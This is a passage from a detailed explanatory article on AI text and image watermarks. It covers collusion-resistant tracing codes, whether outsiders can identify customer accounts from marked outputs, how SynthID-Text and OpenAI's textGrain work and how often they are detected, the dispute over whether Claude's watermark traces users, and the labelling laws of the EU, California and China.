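Tracing even two colluders takes a lot of text. Tardos's original code has 100c² ln(n/ε) positions for c colluders among n accounts, where ε is the accepted chance of accusing anyone innocent. With two colluders, 180 million accounts and an ε of 1%, that makes about 9,400 positions. Later codes are several times shorter, but even 2,000 positions, at one 290-token block each, would require 580,000 tokens, more than most novels contain. A spam campaign might produce that much text, but the forum paragraph is far too short.

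Tracing also takes longer, because the decoder can no longer look up a number in a table. It has to compute a total for each of the n accounts over a codeword whose length grows with log n, which takes time on the order of n log n. These are simple additions, though, and the decoder still needs only 2L of the slower detector runs. The table compares the designs for 180 million accounts, assuming a millisecond per detector run and a billion additions per second.

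| Design | Detector runs | Work after the runs | Total time | Customers splice their replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key per account | 180 million | none | 50 hours | finds each customer whose part is long enough |
| Two keys per digit, 28-bit serial numbers | 56 | one look-up | 0.06 seconds | may name an innocent customer |
| Two keys per digit, Tardos's original code for two colluders | 18,900 | 180 million totals | about half an hour | names at least one of two colluders |

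With the longer code, the detector still needs only one surviving block to show that the model wrote the text, but it has more keys to try.

### Tests since the proof

In at least one practical test, a comparison by Qu and colleagues on 200-token texts, the construction without collusion failed to recover most of the 32-bit messages. Each bit position had only about six tokens on average, far too few for the blocks in the proof. The result is therefore better evidence of how the construction performs on short texts than of whether its guarantee holds.

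Published collusion experiments from 2025 and 2026 cover images and copies of models, which have more room for long codes. *Beyond Bit Matching* (Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard, 2026) gave several users differently marked copies of the same picture and averaged the copies. Nine methods with payloads of 30 to 100 bits never identified all the colluders in a group of five, and the best of them identified both colluders in a pair only 36.5% of the time. Averaging pushes each bit that differs between copies towards the middle, where it favours neither 0 nor 1.

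VectorMark gives each user a random direction in a 1,024-dimensional space instead of a number to decode. When K colluders average their copies, the result still points partly towards each of their directions, with an ideal similarity of 1/√K, while its similarity to any other user's direction is close to zero. In tests with a million registered users and ten colluders, VectorMark identified exactly the right ten 98.0% of the time and flagged an innocent user about 1% of the time. The share of exact results fell to 52.1% with fifteen colluders and 0.7% with twenty.

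Length explains part of this success. In a registry of the same size, a bit-string method with 1,024 bits identified exactly the right five colluders 92.3% of the time, though it almost never did so with ten. Nurlanov and colleagues also tested mosaics, in which each pixel comes from one of the copies. This is the closest image equivalent of splicing text. VectorMark did worse on mosaics than on averages, but better than the two methods they compared it with. When they passed an average of five copies through an image generator, VectorMark no longer identified anyone, though the picture also changed noticeably.

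Like the film reviewers, these users all had the same picture. Customers of a text model who send the same prompt usually get different replies, and they combine them by splicing whole passages instead of averaging. Nurlanov and colleagues add that the guarantees of Tardos codes "do not directly transfer" to neural image marks, which have limited capacity and face attacks that blend pixel values. VectorMark's low rate of false accusations therefore rests on tests of particular attacks, whereas Cohen and colleagues prove a low rate for every efficient attack that leaves enough blocks intact.

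Companies that license copies of a whole model face a problem closer to the reviewers' one. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to plant secret responses in each copy, which the owner can check by sending the right queries. Colluders can send each query to several copies and compare the answers. With 2,048 copies and groups of three colluders, detection was nearly perfect once the total number of fingerprints exceeded 2,048. The owner can query a leaked model as often as necessary to identify its holder, while a leaked text contains only the blocks its writers left in it.

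For text, the protection of innocent customers still depends on the proof's assumptions. *Pin It on Anyone* (2026) shows that someone without the key can steer some multi-bit text marks towards an innocent customer's number. Li and colleagues leave open whether Tardos-style codes could reduce the amount of text required for tracing, and their calculations assume each text comes from a single account.

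## Identifying an account without the key

All the methods described so far need a key. An external observer has no keys or detectors, but may have plenty of text from known sources. Suppose customer 11 runs a review site and has published thousands of signed reviews that the company's model wrote. Account 11's key influenced the wording of all of them, so someone who studies enough of them may learn to recognise that influence and then find it in the anonymous forum paragraph.

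A green-list key makes a model favor certain word pairs, much as a writer does by habit. Suppose the model gives "big" and "large" equal probability after "very". If account 11's key makes "big" green and "large" red there, a δ of 2 raises the share of "very big" from 50% to 88%. If account 12's key does the opposite, the share falls to 12%. One "very big" is therefore 7.4 times as likely in a text from account 11 as in one from account 12, and two such word pairs together are about 55 times as likely.

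One pair of words can't single out an account among 16. On average, four accounts would favour "big", four would favour "large", and the other eight would have both words on the same list. But each account has its own combination of preferences, and the observer has many chances to learn it from what follows common words. In 4,000 texts of 200 tokens, "the" alone would occur about 27,000 times. The observer can't recover the key this way, or work out the green list for a context that never came up, but a rough idea of which words an account favours after common ones may be enough to identify it.

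*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* by Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) shows that this kind of preference can be detected from a model's outputs alone. The team asked models to complete a sentence with a fruit picked at random from four options. The sentence began with words such as "I bought" and ended in a repeated digit. The digit has little effect on an unmarked model's choice, but in a model with a green list, changing the digit changes the green list, so the fruit chosen most often can change too, however the sentence begins. This test reveals that a model has a mark, but an observer also needs examples from an account to connect a pattern with that account.

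### Learning sixteen accounts from their outputs

Aremu and colleagues tested whether a classifier could learn the patterns of up to 16 accounts from such examples. For text, each account had its own green-list key, with γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and a context of one token. For images, each account had its own Tree-Ring mark. The test used the same generating models as the internal-observer experiment, where the detectors identified the right account for at least 96% of outputs.

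All accounts again shared the same prompts. The team used different prompts for training and testing, so the classifier could not succeed by remembering an output or a topic. The team trained BERT-Base, a small language model often used to classify text, on the texts, and CLIP-RN50, an image-recognition model, on the pictures. Each account supplied between 100 and 4,000 labelled outputs for training and another 100 for testing.

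With 100 labelled texts per account, the classifier picked the right account out of 16 for 11.3% of the test texts, not much better than the 6.25% expected from guessing. With 4,000 texts per account, or 64,000 in all, it was right 73.0% of the time. The right account was among its top three choices for 90.0% of texts, compared with 18.75% by chance. The classifier needed fewer examples for the Tree-Ring images and reached 91.0% accuracy on them with 4,000 per account.

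Two controls tested whether the different keys made the accounts identifiable. In the first, the outputs had no watermark but kept their account labels. Accuracy fell to near chance, so the classifier hadn't been identifying accounts from the prompts or the model's ordinary output. In the second, every output had a watermark but all accounts shared one key, and accuracy was again near chance. The classifier must therefore have relied on differences between the accounts' marks.

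The controls give good evidence of cause, but they don't show that a shared key would make customers anonymous. Real customers ask for different things and edit the replies differently. A classifier could learn those differences even without a watermark, and could combine them with the pattern that a separate key leaves.

The 73% figure also applies only to texts from one of the 16 accounts. A classifier that must choose among those accounts will pick one even for a text from another account or a paragraph that a person wrote. An observer of a public forum would need a way to reject such texts, as a payload decoder does.

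### Looking for one account

An observer may care about only one account. Aremu and colleagues picked one of the 16 at random as the target and trained a classifier to separate its texts from those of the other 15. The classifier identified all 100 of the target's test texts and wrongly flagged 48 of the 1,500 others, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. Overall, it classified 97.0% of the texts correctly, but always answering "not the target" would have scored 93.75%.

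In the test, the target wrote one text in 16, and 100 of the classifier's 148 flags were right, or 68%. On a large forum, the target's share would be far smaller. If the target wrote one text in 1,000, the classifier would flag all 100 of the target's texts out of 100,000, but it would also flag 3.2% of the other 99,900, or about 3,200. Only about 3% of the flags would be right.

Several texts by the same anonymous writer could make the evidence much stronger. If the classifier's errors were independent, it would flag both of two texts from another account about once in 1,000 tries, and all three of three texts about once in 30,000. If the odds that the writer was the target started at one in 1,000, two flagged texts would raise the probability to 49%, and three would raise it to 97%. But the errors may well not be independent. If another account's key favours many of the same common words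 as the target's, the classifier may flag that account repeatedly. Aremu and colleagues classified each text separately, so they didn't measure whether the errors were independent.

Collecting the examples is also hard. A customer who published ten marked texts a day would need 400 days to supply 4,000, and the observer could use them all only if the provider kept the same key throughout. A busy company or an automated news site could easily publish enough text, but most individuals probably wouldn't. The labels also have to be right, and an account on a publishing site may belong to several people, or its owner may have several accounts with the model's provider.

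### Longer contexts and other marks

The text experiment used a green list that depends on only one preceding token, so the same lists recur often. Only a list that never changes, like Unigram's, should be easier to learn. If the list depended on four preceding tokens, the observer would need to see the same four tokens many times to learn which tokens an account's watermark favors after them. Aremu and colleagues didn't vary the context length or the strength of the mark.

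An earlier experiment shows that basing a watermark on more tokens doesn't always prevent a classifier from learning to tell keys apart. In *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to distinguish texts made with four different keys. They used SelfHash, a green-list variant based on three preceding tokens and the candidate token. With 100 labelled texts per key, the classifier was right 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 77% with 500 texts per key and about 92% with 5,000.

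These figures aren't directly comparable with the 73%, because there were only four keys and the mark was stronger (δ = 4). SelfHash's use of context probably also helped the classifier. According to Gloaguen and colleagues, SelfHash converts the four tokens to numbers and combines the smallest with the candidate's number. Whether a candidate is green therefore depends on at most two tokens, and pairs of tokens recur far more often than groups of four.

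The 91% result for images doesn't show that the classifier could separate Tree-Ring accounts whose rings differed only in a random seed. The accounts again differed in settings such as the ring's radius, as well as in the pattern, and the classifier may have learned to recognise those settings.

In another test, Gunn, Zhao and Song (2024), in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, compared images made with two keys. They trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on 7,500 images from each key. For every watermark tested except their own, the classifier sorted new images by key perfectly. Tree-Ring is therefore not the only watermark whose keys a classifier can learn to tell apart, although separating two keys is much easier than separating 16.

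None of these classification results covers edited outputs. Paraphrasing would remove many of the word pairs an observer relies on and add the editor's own habits to the text. Cropping or compressing an image could weaken its pattern. Nobody has measured the net effect of such edits on identification.

### Why an undetectable mark should block this route

Aremu and colleagues suggest that distribution-preserving and undetectable watermarks would make accounts harder to identify from outside, but they didn't test either. For undetectable marks, there is a strong theoretical argument. It rests on the definition given by Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, which requires that, for every efficient test D,

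|Pr[D^(Model, Model) = 1] − Pr[D^(Model, Wat_sk) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

The test can send any prompts to two services and can base each prompt on earlier replies. The first service always runs the unmarked model. The second runs either the unmarked model or the version marked with the key sk, which is the only secret. The test returns 0 or 1, and the formula requires the probability of a 1 to be almost the same in both cases. The permitted difference, negl(λ), shrinks faster than one over any polynomial as the security parameter λ grows.

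Suppose 16 accounts have independent keys for such a mark, and someone trains a classifier on their texts. If replacing account 1's texts with unmarked ones noticeably changed the classifier's accuracy, the training and testing procedure could distinguish marked output from unmarked output, which the definition rules out. The same holds as each remaining account's texts are replaced in turn. After all 16 replacements, the experiment is the no-watermark control, in which the classifier can only guess, so its original accuracy must have been close to chance.

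This argument holds for any efficient classifier and any practical number of examples. It applies only to what the mark reveals, so an observer can still recognise a customer by the subject or style of the outputs.

Undetectability gives no protection against anyone who holds the keys. The provider can still run each account's detector, and the account-tracing scheme of Cohen and colleagues relies on an undetectable mark. Christ and colleagues note that once a provider publishes the key, anyone can detect the mark. If the keys and the key mapping leaked, outsiders could trace old texts that they previously could not.

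### One output and many outputs

Preserving the distribution of a single output is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose the provider gives each account a fixed list of random numbers and restarts the list for every reply. The model starts its replies with "Certainly" or "Sure", each with a probability of 50%. If account 11's first number is 0.3 and account 12's is 0.8, all of account 11's replies start with "Certainly" and all of account 12's with "Sure". Averaged over randomly drawn lists, each reply has exactly the right distribution, but an observer could tell the two accounts apart after seeing one reply from each.

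Starting each reply at a random point in the list makes this pattern harder to see, but doesn't remove it. If there are n_key starting points, an account can produce at most n_key different replies to the same prompt under the same settings. Gloaguen and colleagues calculate that n requests will produce on average

R(n) = n_key · (1 − (1 − 1/n_key)^n)

different replies. With 256 starting points, 1,000 requests would produce about 251 different replies, whereas an unmarked model with enough freedom would give nearly 1,000. The team used this difference to detect such marks.

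If each account has its own key, Aaronson's method may leave a clearer pattern than a green list, because it tends to choose the same word whenever a context recurs. With a context of one token, one account's texts might always follow "very" with "big", where a green list would only make "big" more common. The pattern is blurred because the probabilities also depend on the rest of the text, and longer contexts rarely recur. Still, it is a reason to doubt that preserving the distribution of one output is enough to hide an account.

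Some schemes keep a cache of contexts and switch the mark off when one recurs. Gloaguen and colleagues detected these schemes too by asking a model to choose between two fruits and comparing its choices with and without the mark. Their tests worked on distribution-preserving marks in practice, but the tester had to choose the prompts. The tests showed only that a mark was present, and the researchers didn't try to identify accounts.

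Christ and colleagues avoid repeated random numbers by giving every reply its own. Their software first generates tokens with ordinary randomness until the opening has enough entropy to be almost certainly unique. It then feeds the key, this opening and each later position into a pseudorandom function to get the numbers for the rest of the reply. Two replies from the same account therefore use unrelated numbers, even if the prompts are identical. The text doesn't show where the opening ends, so the detector tries every possible end point. Replies with little entropy carry no mark, and Christ and colleagues prove that no undetectable scheme can avoid this.

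For images, Gunn and colleagues get the same property from a pseudorandom code, which produces a fresh codeword for each image to set the signs of the model's starting noise. Without the key, even a large collection of codewords looks like random coin flips. In their two-key test, ResNet18 slowly memorised the training images, but its accuracy on new ones stayed at 50%.

That result supports the argument for undetectability, but the implementation lacks the full guarantee because the team chose settings outside the range that the proof covers. The team warns against relying on these settings where undetectability is critical. In *T2SMark*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2025) later trained the same type of classifier to separate images with this mark from unmarked ones. Any leak is small, since the classifier was right for only 53.2% of 1,000 test images, about two standard deviations above chance.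 With a newer image model, it was right for 51.6%, which is compatible with guessing.

### Whether a fixed payload leaves the same pattern

A provider might give all accounts the same key and put each customer's number in the payload. With the method of Wang and colleagues, this should look much the same to an outside observer as giving each account its own key. The key and the whole message together determine the green lists, so account 11's lists stay the same from text to text and differ from every other account's.

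When each token carries one bit, two accounts share the same lists wherever their bits agree. Accounts 1011 and 1010 would use different lists for only about a quarter of their tokens, and two random 28-bit numbers for about half. This overlap should make accounts harder to tell apart, but it could also help the observer, who could combine texts from every known customer with a 1 at some position to learn which words the software favours for that bit.

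No published experiment appears to have tested whether someone without the key could identify an account by training a classifier on outputs from accounts that share a key and differ only in their payloads. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, a 2026 theoretical paper, warns that a payload such as a user ID may leak through changes in the output's distribution. To prevent this, it requires "strong watermark secrecy", meaning that nobody can extract the message from the output alone.

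The closest experiments used images. Yang and colleagues gave each mark a fixed key and, if it carried a message, a fixed payload, then trained a classifier on 8,000 marked and 8,000 unmarked images. The classifier recognised Gaussian Shading, which can carry a 256-bit payload in the signs of the starting noise, with 99.4% accuracy. This shows that a classifier can tell one account's images from unmarked ones, but not that it can tell two accounts' images apart.

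Yang and colleagues conclude from another measurement that image quality may vary from one customer to another. They ran ten trials, each with a different key and payload, and computed the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far a set of images is from a reference set. The standard deviation between trials was 1.19 for Gaussian Shading, compared with 0.48 for unmarked images. Since the key changed along with the payload, the result can't show how much of the variation came from the payload.

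*Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles* (Gesny and Giboulot, 2026) explains why such differences arise. A distribution-preserving mark may match the model's normal distribution on average over all messages, but each customer always has the same message. With Gaussian Shading, each customer therefore gets images from only part of the possible starting noise, and an unlucky customer might get a part that produces poor pictures. Gunn and colleagues make a similar objection to the method's original proof of "lossless performance", which covers only a single image. The published quality scores seem to come from code that drew a new key for every image, so they wouldn't have shown the effect of reusing the same key.

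Encrypting the message doesn't solve this if the encrypted version is the same in every image. Gesny and Giboulot note that anyone who can recover the starting noise can read the codeword from its signs without understanding it. They worry that a customer could copy someone else's codeword to impersonate them, but an observer could also use the codeword to link images. Two Gaussian Shading images from one account would agree on nearly all the signs, differing only through errors in recovering the noise, while images from different accounts would agree on about half. An observer might then need only one image of known origin instead of thousands. This comparison should fail with Gunn's pseudorandom code because the codeword changes with each image even when the message doesn't.

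A secret key for reading the payload therefore isn't enough to hide the account. *KeyBound* (2026), which describes a watermark for speech recordings, states this limit explicitly. Without the key, its decoder recovers the payload no better than chance, but this guarantee doesn't cover the sound itself, so recordings with different payloads may still be distinguishable. Repeating the sixteen-account experiment with one shared key and sixteen payloads could settle whether the same is true of text.

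## What deployed text watermarks carry and what outsiders can check

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all watermark text that their models write. As the companies describe them, these marks carry no information beyond their presence. Google has marked text from its Gemini apps since 2024. Anthropic announced a mark for its Claude models in August 2026, and OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, both in response to a new EU law. None of these companies lets outsiders inspect how it assigns its keys, so customers can't check whether the mark in their text would identify them.

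| Company | Method | Text that carries the mark | Who can run the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products | Google; the code is public but Gemini's key is not |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Text from 19 Claude models, worldwide | Eligible organisations and some business customers |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU; elsewhere, only if an API customer turns it on | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

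Google published SynthID-Text with a trial on nearly twenty million live Gemini replies, and released the code. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) point out in *Watermarks Without Verification* that anyone can therefore run the method on an open model, but that no public tool can test text from the deployed systems.

Claude's users can't turn the mark off. By December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 marked models, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2. Most of them are also marked when customers use them through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a customer changes the settings for how randomly the model picks words. The detector is in a private preview for regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, EU civil society groups and some businesses that must check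 their own output.

Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that OpenAI planned to mark eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the weeks after 5 October, and that API customers anywhere could switch the mark on for selected models. The detector shows only whether it finds an OpenAI mark, not which user asked for the text. OpenAI keeps the detector off the public web because of missed marks and false positives. For images and audio, however, OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) describes a verification tool that anyone can use.

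### Choosing words by tournament

SynthID-Text picks each word with a knockout tournament:

1. The software draws several candidates at random from the model's ordinary probabilities, so the same word can come up more than once.
2. It feeds the key and the four preceding tokens into a pseudorandom function, which gives every word in the vocabulary a score, called a g-value, for each round.
3. It pairs off the candidates. In each pair, the word with the higher g-value advances, and a random choice settles ties.
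4. It pairs off the winners using the next round's g-values, and continues until one word is left.

In the earlier example, the possible words after "The weather today is" were "mild" (40%), "cold" (10%), "sunny" (30%) and "wet" (20%). Suppose every g-value is 0 or 1, and the first round favours "mild" and "cold" by giving them a 1 and the other two a 0. A pair contains at least one favoured word 75% of the time, so the combined share of "mild" and "cold" rises from 50% to 75%, with "mild" at 60% and "cold" at 15%. If "cold" and "sunny" get a 1 in the second round, "mild" falls to 42%, "cold" and "sunny" each rise to 25.5%, and "wet" falls to 7%.

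A different key would favour different words. Averaged over keys, both members of a pair are equally likely to win, so every word keeps its original probability. This works only with pairs. If three candidates competed at once, two of them "mild" and one "cold", "cold" would win more than a third of the time. SynthID-Text also has a "distortionary" setting, which strengthens the signal but doesn't preserve these probabilities.

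The detector recomputes the g-values and averages them over the text. Unmarked text averages 0.5. In marked text, the first-round average approaches 0.75 when many words are about equally likely, and it is about 0.68 for the four weather words. If only one word is possible, all the candidates are the same and the average is 0.5.

The published scheme is zero-bit because no step takes a message as input. The key and the preceding words fix all the g-values, and the detector returns only a score. Google's released version turns this score into "watermarked", "unwatermarked" or "uncertain". The mark is still zero-bit with three possible answers, because "uncertain" describes the strength of the evidence rather than anything the provider embedded. A company could add a payload by letting an account number influence the g-values, so leaving one out is a design choice.

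OpenAI's textGrain also tests for presence by adding up scores, but it embeds the mark differently. It uses the key to divide the vocabulary into blocks and score them, then favours high-scoring blocks. Words within a block keep their relative probabilities. A budget caps how much the key can reveal about the next word, at a set fraction of the model's entropy at that point. Aaronson's method has no such cap, and its key and context together fully determine the word. Because textGrain leaves some ordinary randomness, identical prompts are less likely to get identical replies.

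Heavily edited text is harder to detect with textGrain than with Aaronson's method, as Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, prove. The budget itself isn't the cause. They construct another scheme that gives up the same amount of entropy and remains detectable where textGrain is not, and they trace the difference to the limited number of random options that textGrain uses at each step. Suppose that a text has n tokens, that a share n^(−p) of them still carries the mark after editing, and that the chance of any word other than the likeliest is about n^(−q). For long texts, detection of textGrain is possible if p + q is below 1/2, while Aaronson's method requires only that 2p + q is below 1. With p and q both at 0.3, Aaronson's mark would still be detectable and textGrain's would not. (The result assumes that the number of random options the software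 uses at each step stays fixed and that the budget doesn't shrink as the text grows.)

### The dispute over tracing

Soon after Anthropic's announcement, many Claude users suspected that the mark secretly identified them. Nemecek and colleagues collected the main objections from documents, press coverage and online discussions with thousands of participants. In the same discussions, users complained both that the mark was trivially easy to remove and that nobody could escape it. A removal tool gained more than ten thousand stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Similar suspicions had arisen in 2025, when people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI said were a by-product of training.

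Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says that nobody could recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat from the mark or its key. According to the company, the key can be used only to estimate how likely it is that Claude partly wrote a text.

InfoQ (2026) says Claude's mark "does not encode customer identity", which would be true even if every customer had a separate key. A zero-bit mark made with one account's key contains no account number, but the provider can still find the account by trying each key. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that the mark "can't be traced to a specific person, organization, or chat", which would be false if the company gave each customer a key and kept a record of which key was whose. Anthropic also writes of "our key" in the singular, so the natural reading is that all customers share one.

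Outsiders can check some of Anthropic's other statements by inspecting Claude's output character by character for hidden symbols and comparing token counts. Nemecek and colleagues report that these checks support the company's account. Whether the mark affects the quality of Claude's writing is harder to test, because Anthropic would have to release matched replies with and without it. Claims about tracing are harder still to check, because even a large release of outputs wouldn't show how many keys exist, whether customers share them or who keeps the records.

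Nemecek and colleagues therefore conclude that no external test can distinguish separate keys from a shared one. Text produced with either reads normally and contains no added symbols. Users can't demonstrate that tracing is possible, nor can Anthropic rule it out. Google's published description doesn't settle the question for Claude or Gemini, because it covers the method but not how either company assigns keys.

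### Comparing accounts from outside

This conclusion holds for a single account's text, but comparing text from different accounts can sometimes reveal separate keys. In the experiment with 16 green-list accounts, a classifier could often tell the accounts apart when they had separate keys but did no better than chance when they shared one. A tester might need far fewer texts than the classifier did, because a tester can choose the prompts.

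Suppose someone opens two Claude accounts and repeatedly asks each to complete "The weather today is" with "mild" or "cold". The four preceding tokens are always the same, so an account's key gives each word the same g-values every time. If the model is equally likely to produce either word and the tournament has many rounds, the key largely determines which word wins. The same word would usually win on both accounts if they shared a key. With separate keys, the usual winners would differ in about half of such sentences, and the chance of them matching in all of 20 different sentences would be about one in a million.

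This works only if the software marks the same context again in a new reply, which schemes that cache contexts may not do. The tester would also have to rule out other differences between the accounts, such as stored memories or different model versions, and compare several batches from each account to see how much the results vary by chance. Aremu and colleagues tested identification by outsiders only on green-list text and Tree-Ring images, so their results don't show how well it would work on SynthID-Text.

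A clear difference that persisted after these checks would be good evidence of separate keys. It wouldn't prove that the company could identify the customers, because it might assign keys by region or server group without recording which customer received which key. But the company would have to explain the difference, particularly if it had said it used a single key.

Finding no difference would prove much less. With only 100 training texts per account, the green-list classifier did little better than guessing, although every account had its own key. A tester who stopped there could easily have concluded that all 16 accounts shared a key. A difference would probably be harder to find in SynthID-Text, because its four-token contexts recur less often in ordinary writing than the one-token contexts in that experiment. An undetectable mark would hide the difference by design.

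The choice of accounts also limits what a negative result shows. A test on a few newly opened accounts would miss separate keys if those accounts all belonged to a group that shares one key while other groups have their own. It would also miss separate keys that the provider reserved for customers it was investigating, or introduced after the test.

Access to the detector wouldn't be enough for outsiders to tell whether a watermark identifies accounts. If the detector finds the mark in texts from 16 accounts, the company may use one key for all of them, or the detector may try many keys and report only whether any matched. Searching millions of keys requires much longer texts to keep false positives rare, so a detector that reliably recognises short texts from many customers probably isn't searching one key per account. Even then, the texts might carry a second mark that this detector ignores.

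An auditor with access to Anthropic's key system could determine whether the company's public denial of tracing is true by checking how it creates, assigns, changes and stores its keys. Nemecek and colleagues note that auditors do such work in other security-critical fields, but nobody outside Anthropic has this access. A shared key seems more likely than separate keys for each account. It lets the company check a text with one detector run, and having denied tracing, Anthropic would risk a great deal if a mapping between keys and accounts were discovered. These are reasons to believe the denial, but they don't verify it.

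### How often the detectors succeed

Separate keys would help little with tracing if the detector often missed the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open SynthID-Text code on two open instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used the setting that preserves the probabilities of a single reply, generated marked and unmarked answers to 500 questions, and set the threshold so that the detector would wrongly flag 1% of the unmarked answers.

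At 200 tokens, the detector found the mark in 39% of the marked prose from each model. At 400 tokens, it found the mark in 59% of Gemma's marked prose and 56% of Llama's. The mark affected the quality of the prose no more than changing the random seed (the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices).

Detecting the mark in code was close to guessing. A marked program scored higher than an unmarked one 55% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Llama, against 50% by chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the mark, because code left so little choice for the mark to influence. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1% of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. The mark lowered the share of Llama's programs that passed their tests from 63.8% to 60.7%, but had no measurable effect on Gemma's. Anthropic likewise tells users that code carries less of the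 mark.

Google also distributes a trained detector, which may detect more watermarked text than the simple average that Nemecek and colleagues used. The settings inside Claude and Gemini are unknown. OpenAI reports higher detection rates for textGrain. At the same target of 1% false positives, Rijo gives about 80% for 200-token psychology passages and 95% for 400-token ones. OpenAI's rates were much lower for mathematics, and changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. The two tests used different models and texts, so they don't show which method is better.

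Tracing requires stricter thresholds than these. With separate keys for 16 customers and an overall false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold rises from 2.33 standard deviations to 3.23. If the scores follow normal curves, the 39% detection rate for 200-token prose would fall to between 12% and 24%, depending on how much the strength of the mark varies between texts. With 180 million keys, the rate would be about 1% at most. A provider trying to trace short chatbot replies to accounts would therefore usually have to decline to name one.

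This seems to conflict with the sixteen-account experiment, where Aremu and colleagues identified the right account for at least 96% of outputs with every method, including SynthID-Text. The kind of text generated may explain much of the difference. Aremu and colleagues took their prompts from a broad collection of web pages, whereas Nemecek and colleagues had instruction-tuned models answer questions, which probably left the models less choice of words. The lower figure is probably the better guide to what to expect from a chatbot.

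False positives could be a more serious problem. The main detector in Google's paper is trained to score text, and no formula gives the scores expected by chance, so its operator must use sample texts to set the threshold. Dao and colleagues did this with web pages for 1,000 keys, aiming for a 1% false-positive rate. On more text from the same source, almost every key worked as intended. On human-written Python code, every key had a false-positive rate above 1.5%, and the keys wrongly flagged more than a third of the samples on average.

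If 16 customers had separate keys, such a piece of code would match more than five of the keys on average, even though no model wrote it. Dao and colleagues suspect that the deployed detectors work this way but couldn't confirm it. When they set thresholds on one year's web pages and tested them on pages from later years, this detector's error rates drifted faster than those of any other text method.

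The simpler SynthID-Text detector, which averages g-values, has a formula for its false positive rate and did much better. When that rate was set to 1%, no more than 5.1% of keys had an actual rate above 1.5% on any collection. For textGrain, which Dao and colleagues rebuilt from OpenAI's technical report, the figure was 4.5%. With the much stricter threshold they recommend, neither method had any such keys. The SynthID-Text detector still found 93.4% of marked 1,000-token texts and the textGrain detector found 99.9%, so long texts can be tested reliably.

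A correct match doesn't show what the model did. If a person writes an article and has Claude translate it, the mark covers the whole text because Claude chose every word. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that even proofreading might trigger the detector, though Anthropic expects a few corrected commas to leave too little of a mark to find. OpenAI's detector also can't determine who created a text or how much a human contributed, according to Sharma's *ChatGPT users, your AI-written text will soon carry a hidden watermark* (2026). If the provider kept a copy of the customer's request, it may be able to find out what the model did.

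### Tracing a text through the provider's logs

A provider that stores its replies can trace a text even if its watermark doesn't identify the account. Suppose someone gives Anthropic the anonymous forum paragraph. The company runs its detector, finds that Claude was probably involved, and searches its stored replies for the same wording. A match identifies the account, the time and the prompt. The company could also search its logs without running the detector.

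Tracing a passage by searching logs takes much less text than tracing it by watermark. Ten billion stored replies of 1,000 tokens each contain about ten trillion places where a passage could begin, and singling out one of them takes about 43 bits. If the model's output had one bit of entropy per token, an unedited 50-token passage would match an unrelated place in the logs by chance less than 1% of the time. Under the earlier assumptions, finding one watermark key among 180 million took about 715 tokens.

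A match in the logs can still point to the wrong source, because two customers may receive the same standard definition, or a customer may paste in someone else's article and ask for a corrected copy. Rewording makes exact searches fail, though the provider can look for surviving fragments or for replies with a similar meaning. A search finds nothing if the provider never stored the reply or has deleted it.

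These abilities strengthen the objection that a watermark adds nothing to what a provider can already monitor with its logs. Aremu and colleagues reply that a mark, unlike a log, stays in the text when it is shared, and anyone granted access to the detector can check for it. An outsider who has learned an account's pattern can check for it without the provider's cooperation.

If Anthropic kept complete logs, giving each account its own watermark key would help the company mainly with texts edited too heavily to find by searching the logs but not heavily enough to destroy the mark. The keys could help outsiders more. A forum that wanted to trace ten million posts through Anthropic's logs would have to send them to the company and ask for the names, and the company could refuse. If the forum had a detector for every account and a list matching keys to accounts, it could run the search itself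 and repeat it on every new post.

But that extra power depends on marks that differ between accounts. If all of Claude's customers share a key, as Anthropic's statement implies, police with access to the detector learn only that Claude was probably involved, and they still need the logs to find the customer. Knowing which company to ask is useful, though, when a text could have come from any of a dozen models. Because Anthropic offers detection as an online service, organisations can test texts without holding the key.

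A provider that gave each account its own key could delete its logs after a month and still trace a long enough text to an account years later, provided it kept the keys and a record of which account each belonged to.

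## What the law requires a mark to say and who may read it

Companies can build marks that identify a customer, but the AI-labelling laws of the European Union, California and China don't require them to. EU law requires a mark to show only that AI generated or altered the content. The laws of California and China also require information about the content's origin, including the company and a unique number or identifier. Neither law requires the customer's name, but a company that records which customer received which number can use it to identify the customer.

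| | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hidden mark must show | That AI generated or manipulated the content | Company, AI system and version, time, unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content | That the content is AI-generated, the company's name or code, and a content number |
| Content covered | Text, images, video, audio | Images, video, audio | Text, images, video, audio, virtual scenes |
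| Where the mark goes | Watermark, plus signed metadata if the file format allows it | Any hidden form that is very hard to remove | File metadata; watermarks are optional |
| Who can read it | The public, but companies may limit text detectors to verified experts | The public, through a free tool | Platforms must check it; anyone who can open the metadata can read it |
| In force since | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, amended on 30 September | 1 September 2025 |

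### The EU asks a yes-or-no question

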